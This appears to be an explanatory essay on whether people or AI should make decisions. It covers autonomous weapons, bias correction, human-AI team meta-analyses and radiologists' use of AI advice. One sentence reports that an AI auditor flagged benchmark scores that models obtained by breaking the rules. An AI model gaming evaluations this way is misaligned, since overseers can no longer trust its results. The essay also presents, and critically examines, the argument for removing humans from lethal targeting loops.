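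It also didn't test the choice of problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models read the literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, which they compared with papers people published in 2026. The proposals agreed with the ideas in those papers only 18% as much as the papers agreed with one another. Disagreeing with human researchers isn't necessarily a fault, but experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI also rated the AI proposals lower, most of all on chance of success. The models included small or older ones such as Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

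It can also be hard to say what counts as a better decision. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced researchers' choices between pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimates that other researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, nobody can be sure which party is stronger, so it is unclear who should decide under a rule of leaving the decision to the stronger party.

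Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This is weaker evidence that people outperform AI than it may seem. Steering can mean telling the machine what to build, which someone has to do however well it writes code. The figure also measures how often people took part, not how often they improved the result.

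### Frank Kendall and autonomous weapons

Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, applies this view to decisions about killing. In July 2026 he said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, we should "let the AI do it" (Military Times, *Let the AI do it*, 2026). He added that we must be confident that it is better. He said the machine should start out better than people at their best, and the Air Force should test whether it does exactly what its designers intended. He also pointed out that a machine is never tired or afraid.

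Kendall's second argument is about speed. In December 2023 he said, "If the human being is in the loop, you will lose" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?*, 2024). He thought people could supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene. His argument doesn't depend on the machine having better judgment, because even a correct decision is useless if it comes after the missile has hit. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have long had fully automatic modes for this reason.

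His evidence for the machine's skill is narrower than his conclusion. He flew in an AI-controlled F-16 and judged the AI as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. But flying well against a known opponent is a different skill from telling a soldier from a civilian, so tests of one can't justify the confidence he asks for in the other.

### Replies

People who want to keep a human involved argue that the person may have information the machine lacks, that conditions may change, and that someone has to notice when the machine fails. Evidence can settle these arguments because they concern accuracy. The same people also argue that someone must be accountable for the decision, and accountability would matter even if the machine were always more accurate.

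The broken leg is the classic case of a person knowing something the program doesn't. A radiologist may likewise know that a shadow on the lung is a scar from surgery that the program has no record of. This justifies an override in that case but not a general right to overrule the program. A hospital could record every override, check how the cases turned out, and keep the practice only where overrides were right more than half the time. It could also give the program the patient's surgical history, so the radiologist would have one fewer reason to step in.

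The comparison between person and program can go out of date when conditions change. A program that learned from one scanner may do worse on its replacement, and updates that improve a program on most tasks may make it worse on others. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that generative models change too often for the military to test them once and then use them indefinitely. Jaffe and Sherburn's three-month doubling time suggests that a result in the person's favour can also go out of date quickly. This is a good reason to test both parties repeatedly. Between tests, a person's hunch that conditions have changed still has to be right more often than wrong to be worth acting on.

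Noticing that a program has failed takes less skill than correcting its individual answers. Someone who sees that a program has marked every scan as normal since last night's update can switch it off without being good at reading scans.

This is the most convincing of the replies about accuracy, because a machine's good average is a poor guide to what happens when it breaks. But Fitts and his colleagues doubted that people monitor machines well, and software can do much of the monitoring. In TasteVal, an AI auditor checked every run for scores that a model had obtained by breaking the rules, and the researchers then examined each submission it flagged.

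Kendall agrees with many of his critics on accountability. "You don't enforce laws against machines; you enforce them against people," he said, according to Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023). In a July 2024 interview with Breaking Defense, he was still asking whether to blame the user, the designer, the tester or someone in the chain of command. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), an excerpt from his book, he answers that all of them have a duty to make sure a weapon complies with the law of armed conflict, as do the people who buy it and the politicians who approve its use. He also suggests making a named official responsible for testing and verifying each system, much as officials certify that aircraft are safe to fly.

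Spreading a duty across so many people could let each of them blame the others, so the named official may be the most useful part of the proposal. If it works, a person can answer for the decision to use a machine without approving each thing it does. Requiring approval for each action can be worse for accountability, because an operator with two seconds to approve a strike takes the blame for a choice the machine has in practice already made.

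## The case that a machine can catch human biases

A machine can also help without taking over the decision, by checking a person's judgment for bias. The best-known evidence comes from American bail hearings, where judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, discusses an algorithm that was much better than judges at predicting which defendants would flee, largely because judges gave too much weight to the current charge. For example, they released some high-risk defendants whose latest offence was minor. Sunstein calls this "current offense bias" and compares it to availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

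In a version for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he writes that algorithms can "eliminate the effects of cognitive biases". That goes further than the bail research, because an algorithm that avoids a bias in its own predictions hasn't yet changed a judge's mind. To correct a person, a machine and its designers would need to:

1. record the person's judgment before the machine's output can influence it;
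2. compare the judgment with some standard;
3. work out whether any gap comes from a bias or from something the person knows and the machine doesn't;
4. respond in a way that improves biased judgments and leaves sound ones alone.

Software could try to catch a person's biases by computing the correct answer, looking for a pattern across many of their decisions, supplying considerations they neglected, or prompting them to reflect. The last two methods don't require a known answer, but without one the software can't determine whether the person needed help.

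### Computing the correct answer

Base-rate neglect is a bias that software can catch in this way. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, describes giving 160 gynaecologists the figures for breast screening: 1% of women have cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Most of the gynaecologists (60%) put the chance of cancer after a positive test at 80% to 90%, and another 19% said 1%. Software would apply Bayes' rule:

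(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

A doctor who answers 80% is about 71 percentage points too high, so the software can flag the answer with confidence. It can also test a possible cause of the error. The doctor may have confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive (90%) with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. If so, the doctor's answer shouldn't change much when the prevalence does, even though the correct answer rises to 53% at a prevalence of 10% and to 81% at 30%. A doctor who says 80% each time is neglecting the base rate.

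The software could then show the doctor the right number, or restate the problem in an easier form. Gigerenzer recommends counts, such as 9 cancers among 98 positive tests. After one training session, 87% of the gynaecologists could convert the probabilities to counts and calculate the answer themselves. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) found that physicians got 10% of such problems right when they saw probabilities and 46% when they saw counts. Changing the wording therefore helped a lot, though physicians still got more than half of the problems wrong.

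The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. If the patient came to a specialist clinic where 30% of women like her have cancer, the doctor's estimate of 80% is about right, and software that assumes a rate of 1% would replace it with a wrong one.

Many judgments have no agreed right answer for a machine to compute. Suppose you receive $1,000 and can either take another $500 or toss a coin for another $1,000 or nothing. In a separate problem, you receive $2,000 and must either give back $500 or toss a coin to decide whether you lose $1,000 or nothing. Both problems offer the same choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first problem and the coin toss in the second.

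Software can point out that these choices are inconsistent, but it can't determine which one to change. A cautious person would take the certain amount both times, and someone who enjoys risk would toss the coin both times. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave this pair of problems to language models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* and counted only the cautious pair of answers as rational, so their standard of rationality includes a preference for caution.

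### Finding a pattern across many decisions

Hundreds of odd decisions of the same kind need an explanation, even if any one of them may be justified. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital, where physicians decided whom to test for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. They trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict the test results. On the remaining third, they used the model to find groups of patients whom the physicians might have misjudged, then checked what happened to them.

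The physicians tested some patients too readily and others not readily enough. By the study's estimate, 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. Many patients whom the model rated as high-risk went untested, and in the next 30 days they had serious heart problems at rates above the thresholds in clinical guidelines. Some of the hospital's shifts tested more readily than others, and high-risk patients seen on those shifts had 34.7% fewer deaths over the following year.

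To find out why the physicians erred, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared the model that best predicted whom physicians tested with the model that best predicted the test results. The physicians seemed to use a much simpler model of risk and to give too much weight to symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack, such as chest pain. Nobody could have seen this pattern in a single patient's chart. The researchers call their evidence on the causes of the errors suggestive.

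The researchers had good reason not to treat every disagreement with the model as a physician's error. The model didn't normally have the patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the researchers added the available recordings, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had them. The physicians had often seen reassuring information that the model lacked, so the researchers had to use patients' outcomes to determine who was right.

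The same approach can show whose overrides to trust. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A court with records of each judge's overrides could let the remaining 10% keep overriding the algorithm.

Software could also look for biases in one person's work. *Personalized Detection of Cognitive Biases in Actions of Users from Their Logs* (2022) looks in users' activity logs for anchoring and for recency bias, which is relying too much on one's latest actions. According to the paper, large sets of actions already labelled as biased or unbiased don't exist and would be costly to make. When decisions are rare or their results are slow to appear, as when a company chooses a chief executive, there may never be enough data.

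### Supplying what the person missed, or asking them to think again

A doctor who has settled on pneumonia may stop looking for anything else. Software could list the findings that pneumonia doesn't explain, or name two other diseases that would explain them. It would need to identify what the doctor hasn't considered, but it could do that without determining the correct diagnosis.

The US National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a 2021 experiment on planning helicopter routes. When the software proposed one flight path, pilots tended to follow it even if another would have saved fuel and time. When the display showed the constraints and several possible paths, they were more likely to choose the best route. The result is encouraging, but the experiment compared two kinds of machine help, and the single suggestion may have caused the narrow thinking that pilots avoided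 with the wider display.

Software might do even less and only prompt the doctor to consider what evidence would change the diagnosis. Silvia Mamede and colleagues tested this kind of reflection without AI in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). They studied whether recent experience with a disease led trainee doctors to diagnose it wrongly in later cases, and whether a structured second look at the findings helped. According to Health Imaging, they concluded that reflection may counteract the bias. Staal, Alsma and colleagues, who later induced the same bias in 117 trainees, caution that slower reasoning is not necessarily more accurate.

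A prompt on every case also reaches people who were already right. Suppose a radiologist is right on 70 scans out of 100, and the prompts lead them to change a tenth of those answers to wrong ones. The prompts then have to correct more than 7 of the 30 wrong answers, or about 23%, to improve the radiologist's overall accuracy.

### Bias and noise

A machine can make people more accurate without reducing any bias. In work that Peter Attia's *How to make better decisions* summarizes, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein split the total error in a set of judgments into bias, here meaning the average error, and noise, which the variance measures:

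mean squared error = bias² + variance

This is because each error is the average error plus a deviation from it. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the deviations do.

Suppose a doctor's predictions of recovery time are 4 days too long on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 days. The mean squared error is 4² + 3² = 25. Software that made the doctor perfectly consistent would reduce it only to 16, because every prediction would still be 4 days too long. Software that removed the average error but left the scatter would reduce it to 9.

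Better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a machine has corrected a bias. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they were modeled on, yet they would have kept any bias in the clinicians' rules. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) attributes the bail algorithm's success both to its being less biased than the judges and to its having no noise.

The average error can also hide a cognitive bias. If a judge is too lenient when the current charge is minor and too harsh when it is serious, the errors may cancel out. To find the bias, a researcher has to calculate the average error separately for minor and serious charges.

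### Sensible shortcuts and hidden causes

Some apparent biases are useful shortcuts. Gigerenzer has long objected to treating them all as defects, because a simple rule can work well in the environment where people use it (*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, 2018). The National Academies' committee adds that many biases save mental effort and allow fast decisions. A physician is usually right to rely on a stereotype and suspect a heart attack as soon as a patient reports crushing chest pain.

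Saving effort matters less for software, so it can run the longer calculation while the physician acts. Outcomes can also show where a shortcut fails, as they did for the untested heart patients. The objection still applies to software that interrupts every quick judgment. It would be better to interrupt only when a mistake would be serious and there is time to reconsider.

A bias is also hard to identify from one case. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to look for cognitive biases in eight written cases. The physicians couldn't agree on which biases were present, and they found twice as many when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis. The physicians were themselves showing hindsight bias, and software trained on their labels would learn it too.

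Software can detect an error without knowing its cause if it can compute the right answer. The doctor's estimate of 80% is wrong whether it came from base-rate neglect or a typing error. The cause matters more when the software has to choose a remedy. In a review of diagnostic errors, Norman (2016) found that teaching doctors to recognize biases didn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganize their medical knowledge had small but consistent benefits. Naming a disease the doctor has overlooked therefore seems more promising than warning "you may be anchoring."

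### Biases in language models

A machine that shares a person's bias can't be relied on to catch it, and language models may pick up human biases from the writing they learn from. Bini and colleagues gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 six classic questions about preferences, such as the paired gambles, and ten about beliefs, such as base rates. Newer and larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions but mostly the typical human answer to five of the six preference questions, so it would have been better at checking probabilities than investment choices.

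Telling the models to think like a rational investor increased rational answers by only 4.3% on preferences and 3.3% on beliefs. Adding a summary of the classic human mistakes and a warning to avoid them reduced rational answers by about 29% on three of the preference questions.

Current models have almost no trouble with base rates when the numbers are set out clearly. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash problems much like the screening one, and their errors were close to zero. They would easily catch the error of the doctor who said 80%. But medical notes read more like stories than tables, and in a small pilot with four problems told as stories, the older GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average.

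Anchoring has been more persistent. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 management decisions. An irrelevant number shifted every model's answers towards it, by about 16% of the answer scale on average. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce this or any of the other five biases tested. Jhang found that irrelevant numbers had only small effects on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so newer models may be less affected, though the two studies used different questions.

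Kraishan also found that describing the same options as gains or losses shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction from people's, by about 34% of the scale. When a person and a model err in opposite directions, averaging their answers may cancel some of the error, but a person who simply adopts the model's answer takes on the model's bias instead.

The user might also pass a bias on to the model. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, put a biased message from a user before the question. This increased measured bias in six of eight older models, but a neutral message usually increased it more, so the effect came mainly from having an earlier message at all. The models showed no special tendency to copy the user's particular bias. With anchoring, though, the doctor's first estimate could become the anchor, so it seems wise to get the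 model's answer before showing it the doctor's.

### The National Academies' judgment in 2022

The National Academies' committee wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet shown that AI reduces or eliminates human decision bias in complex real-world settings, though people often assume it will. The committee also doubted that people could check a machine's output independently, because the output shapes how they look at the evidence. It called for research on systems that predict an individual's biases and adapt to them.

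Researchers have since run more trials with human participants, many using language models. But the committee's standard is hard to meet, because the right answer to a real decision is seldom known. Mullainathan and Obermeyer came close by using patients' outcomes to identify physicians' errors, but they didn't test whether showing physicians those errors would lead them to make fewer.

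## Do teams beat their better member?

In experiments, human-machine teams have on average done better than the person alone but worse than the better of their two members. This supports letting the better member decide. But results vary widely between experiments, and some researchers think the usual experiment gives people too little chance to learn when the machine is wrong.

### The 2024 review

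In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment reported separate results for the person, the AI and the team. Most tested traditional AI, such as programs that classify images or predict prices, and few tested generative AI.

On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy on average. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have assumed the combination would do quite a bit better.

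The average for synergy depended heavily on the task and on which member was stronger:

| Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended answers) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

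Only 34 of the comparisons came from creation tasks. Their average could easily be zero, but it was significantly better than the average for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix inspiration with routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do the part that suits them. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between the answers.

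The split by strength depends partly on where the team starts. If a radiologist is right on 70% of scans and the program on 80%, the program's advice has to raise the radiologist's accuracy by ten points for the team to match the program. If the radiologist is right on 80% and the program on 70%, any net gain from the advice counts as synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues add that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when the machine is wrong. The seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined showed the same split.

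Two statistical problems affect these averages, in opposite directions. Smaller experiments tended to report more augmentation, which suggests that journals were more likely to publish successes, so the augmentation figure of 0.64 may be too high. The synergy figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers compared each team with whichever member happened to score higher. Suppose the radiologist and the program each have a true accuracy of 75%, but score 73% and 77% on the test scans. A team that scores 76% then counts as a failure, although it beat the true accuracy of both members. This bias is smaller when one member is much more accurate than the other, as in many of the worst results.

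### The 2026 update on generative AI

*AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, repeats the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Its average is 0.53 for augmentation (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) and −0.35 for synergy (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy average comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments. Leaving out eight experiments with extreme results changes it to −0.20, so its negative sign looks more reliable than its exact size.

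The intervals for synergy in 2024 and 2026 overlap, so there is no clear evidence that generative AI has made teams better or worse relative to their stronger member. This is disappointing because the 2024 review had named generative AI for creation tasks as an especially promising way to achieve synergy.

The 2024 review found the largest gains over the team's better member, known as synergy, when the person was stronger than the AI. That result may not have carried over to the 2026 data either. In those data, teams beat the person by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was.

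Teams showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) when people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks. The three such experiments in the 2024 review had an average synergy of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The newer result is more encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 can easily occur by chance. Experiments that divided the labour may also have differed from the others in other ways.

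AI agents did nearly all the work of the update. The researchers began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. The agents then followed citations to and from every paper they accepted, which brought the total to 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra read the full papers, accepted 420, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants.

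Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, and had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 check another 30. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. Because the samples are small, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in nearly one paper in ten. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. The agents accept only peer-reviewed papers in English, so the averages lag behind the AI systems in use.

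### Why the average predicts little for one team

A hospital can't learn much about its own radiologists from an average of −0.35. More than 92% of the variation in the 2026 results reflects real differences between the experiments and not chance in the sampling. The interval of −0.52 to −0.18 only describes how precisely the researchers know the average, and single experiments spread out much further. A rough estimate of their standard deviation takes half the width of the interval, divides it by two to get the standard error, and multiplies by the square root of the number of experiments:

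(0.17 / 2) × √54 ≈ 0.62

If the results follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −1.6 and 0.9, and more than a quarter are above zero. A hospital that knew only the average should expect its team to do worse than its better member, but shouldn't be very surprised if the team does better.

The average also mixes gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. Researchers who measure the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who don't, so the 54 experiments may not represent the rest.

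### Whether the experiments gave people a fair chance

A radiologist who never finds out which diagnoses were right can't learn when to trust a diagnostic program. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and recorded what chances people had to learn. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, which means telling people the correct answer after cases.

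Synergy averaged 0.12 (95% interval −0.28 to 0.34) with feedback and −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) without it. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. Synergy then averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the work, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, calls the earlier verdict on such teams overly pessimistic.

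The evidence is weaker than the press release suggests. The interval around 0.30 runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so explanations with feedback may have produced no synergy. The interval around −0.31 runs from −0.48 to −0.11, which is entirely below zero. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so teams in the studies with feedback may have done better for some other reason. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies, one at a time.

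The 24 comparisons that combine explanations with feedback also come from only four studies. In one, people judged product reviews and answered questions from a law school entrance test. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) re-examined that study's data from 1,621 people. On average, the teams did better than either the person alone or the AI alone, but people gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Feedback may still have helped them decide how far to trust the AI in general, but it evidently didn't teach them to catch its mistakes.

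Some experiments may also have given people too little information to find the best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call a decision biased unless people had that information. In one imagined study, people decide whether to book flights, and an AI predicts which flights will be late. The researchers tell people that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late.

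Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it warns that a flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, the warning is right 80% of the time. If one flight in ten is late, it is right only 31% of the time:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best choice is to avoid the flight in the first case and book it in the second. Even a perfectly rational person couldn't tell which case applied, so a researcher has no grounds for accusing people of trusting the AI too much.

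Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39, the decisions had right answers, and all 39 papers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave people enough information to find the best decision in at least one version of the experiment, and four others described their methods too vaguely to tell whether they did.

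This criticism undermines many claims about human bias, but not the comparison between teams and machines. If a team scored 69% and the AI 73%, the AI did better, regardless of what the team knew. Hullman and colleagues accept that researchers can still compare groups in this way. The criticism does change how the result might be explained. A team can fall short because nobody told the person what they needed to know, and a workplace may be able to fix that. Why people misjudge advice even when they have the information is a separate question.

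### A team that beat both members

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people in a classroom played a game about ordering stock. In each period they decided how much of a product to order, earned money on what they sold, and paid to store what was left. Demand came from a fashion retailer's real sales. In some games, orders could arrive late or never arrive. The score was the player's profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand without storing any leftovers, so players could not reach a perfect score of 1.

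A standard formula recommended an order in each period. In some arrangements, Google's Gemini 3 Flash also saw the formula's recommendation and made its own. Each person was due to play three games, one under each of three arrangements, in a random pairing. The researchers also ran the formula and the model without people:

| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
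| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Model, advised by the formula, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the model | 0.534 |

Baek and colleagues put the better single party at 0.484, slightly above the model's average, apparently because they picked the better party separately for each game. The team's 0.534 is about 10% higher, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). The "person alone" in this comparison already had the formula's help, so the result shows what a person and a language model add to each other when both have the formula, not how either would do unaided.

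Comparing average scores can show synergy even if no team beats its better member. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the people score 40 and the other half score 60, so people also average 50. If the weaker people copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the teams average 55, although each team only matches its better member.

Nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so Baek and colleagues couldn't measure each person's gain directly. They calculated a minimum for the share of people who gained. Let a be the better of a person's own score and the model's, and b the person's score with the model's help. Then for any score t:

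share who gained ≥ (share with a ≤ t) − (share with b ≤ t)

If 70% of people would score at or below some mark without the combination and only 20% do with it, at least 50% of people must have gained. The researchers chose the mark that gave the largest difference in each game, which put the minimum share of people who gained at 60%, 30% and 36%.

The first of these is fairly convincing. The other two are weaker, because each group had only about 20 people, and the largest difference picked from groups that small can be 15 points or more by chance. The average individual gain was also clearly positive only in the first game. In the second it was slightly negative, so if nearly a third of people gained, others must have lost.

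The players' choices show how they improved on the model. When an order had gone missing, the formula still counted it as on its way, and the model sometimes followed the formula. People noticed and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand, and ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. The model often did these things too. The partnership worked because people sometimes noticed what the model had missed, which supports the argument from different mistakes better than the argument from different strengths. A stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash might miss less, leaving people less to add.

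Riedl and Weidmann report another positive case, in which the AI was much more accurate than the average person. They analysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 71% of the time. People who could chat with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that these people changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions, and a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6%.

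People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence that conversation achieves something that one-way advice doesn't. That is plausible, but a conversation also gives the model several attempts at a question, so some of the gain might have appeared if a program had reworded the question and asked the model again.

### Whether synergy is the right yardstick

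Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to judge human-machine teams by synergy, meaning whether the team beats both of its members, because most people who praise such teams assume that it does. They make an exception for cases where a person has to make the decision anyway.

Researchers define synergy differently. Riedl and Weidmann define it as the gain from the joint process, and their main figures of 16 to 24 percentage points compare people with AI to people without it. Vaccaro and colleagues define this kind of gain as augmentation. The lower figure is for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was right only 39% of the time alone.

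Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue against using synergy as the gold standard. A hospital can establish synergy only once it knows the right answers, so it doesn't help a radiologist decide whether to trust their own reading of a scan or the program's. Synergy is also purely relative. If a radiologist is right on 50% of scans and a program on 52%, a team that is right on 55% achieves synergy, but no hospital should use it. An overall gain can also hide harm to some patients. For example, a team could raise overall accuracy from 80% to 82% while lowering it to 70% for one patient in ten.

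Their simplest counterexample is a perfect machine. No team can beat it, so synergy is impossible, yet a person who always defers to it is completely reliable. A negative average may therefore reflect good machines as well as bad teamwork. Ferrario and colleagues would keep synergy as one sign that a team is reliable, alongside others such as how it performs for different groups and whether it stays accurate after software updates.

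*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also calls for measuring more than accuracy and speed, but its main focus is still synergy. It argues that testing AI together with people would reward abilities that current tests undervalue, such as asking a person useful questions or helping them learn. A team could score well on these abilities and still make worse decisions than its machine would alone, so these scores can't replace comparing the team's results with the machine's.

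Synergy remains the correct test when someone could use the machine alone, but the objections are right that other choices need other comparisons. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), researchers tried to reproduce the findings of social science papers. Human teams with AI assistance had no measurable advantage over those without it and detected fewer major errors, so adding AI achieved neither augmentation nor synergy. Yet AI working on its own reproduced 37% of the results, which could be useful for the many papers that nobody has the time or money to check.

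Cost can also make a team not worth using even when it achieves synergy. Suppose a program alone is right on 80 scans in 100, and a radiologist working with it is right on 82 but spends ten minutes on each. The hospital pays for nearly 17 hours of the radiologist's time to get two more scans right. That time is probably well spent if those two are early cancers the program missed, but the radiologist could do more good elsewhere if they are false alarms that a cheap second scan would have cleared.

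## How people weigh a machine's advice

Doctors' average accuracy can stay the same even when they see predictions from a program that is more accurate than most of them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 227 professional radiologists first reported in 2023. They think the radiologists gave the program's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as new evidence, although the program had used the same X-rays.

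### The radiologist experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. For each possible abnormality, they gave the probability that it was present and could recommend treatment or follow-up. The program was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It based its predictions only on the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether radiologists saw the program's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results.

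Most of the radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once. Another 68 read the same patients' X-rays both with and without the predictions, so the researchers could see how each person's judgment changed.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average judgment of five chest specialists at another hospital. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those specialists. The main results cover two broad kinds of abnormality.

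The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between their probabilities and the program's by 18%, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve, and only 48% of them did better with the predictions than without. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information that the program lacked. The researchers estimate that an ideal combination of a radiologist's judgment and the program's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

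The average did not change because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists performed better when the program gave a confident prediction that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

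To work out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues started from Bayes' rule. Odds are the chance that a patient has a condition divided by the chance that they don't. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the program gives a particular prediction for patients with the condition than for patients without it. The researchers let each source of evidence have its own weight:

log(final odds) = b × log(program's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

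A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they have already seen. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the program's prediction is four times as common in patients who have the condition as in patients who don't. If the two judgments are independent, the correct estimate is 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 30%.

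Underweighting can't explain the harm by itself. Someone who gives good advice too little weight adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a person is still better off with the advice. They identify the other cause as correlation neglect, which means treating the machine's advice as independent evidence when it rests on information the person already has.

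Suppose 10% of patients have the condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance of disease. A program's prediction from the same shadow is 30%. If the program is more accurate at interpreting shadows and the radiologist has no other evidence, the radiologist should lower that estimate towards 30%. But 30% is well above 10%, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence takes it as another sign of disease. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's answer rises from 40% to about 50%.

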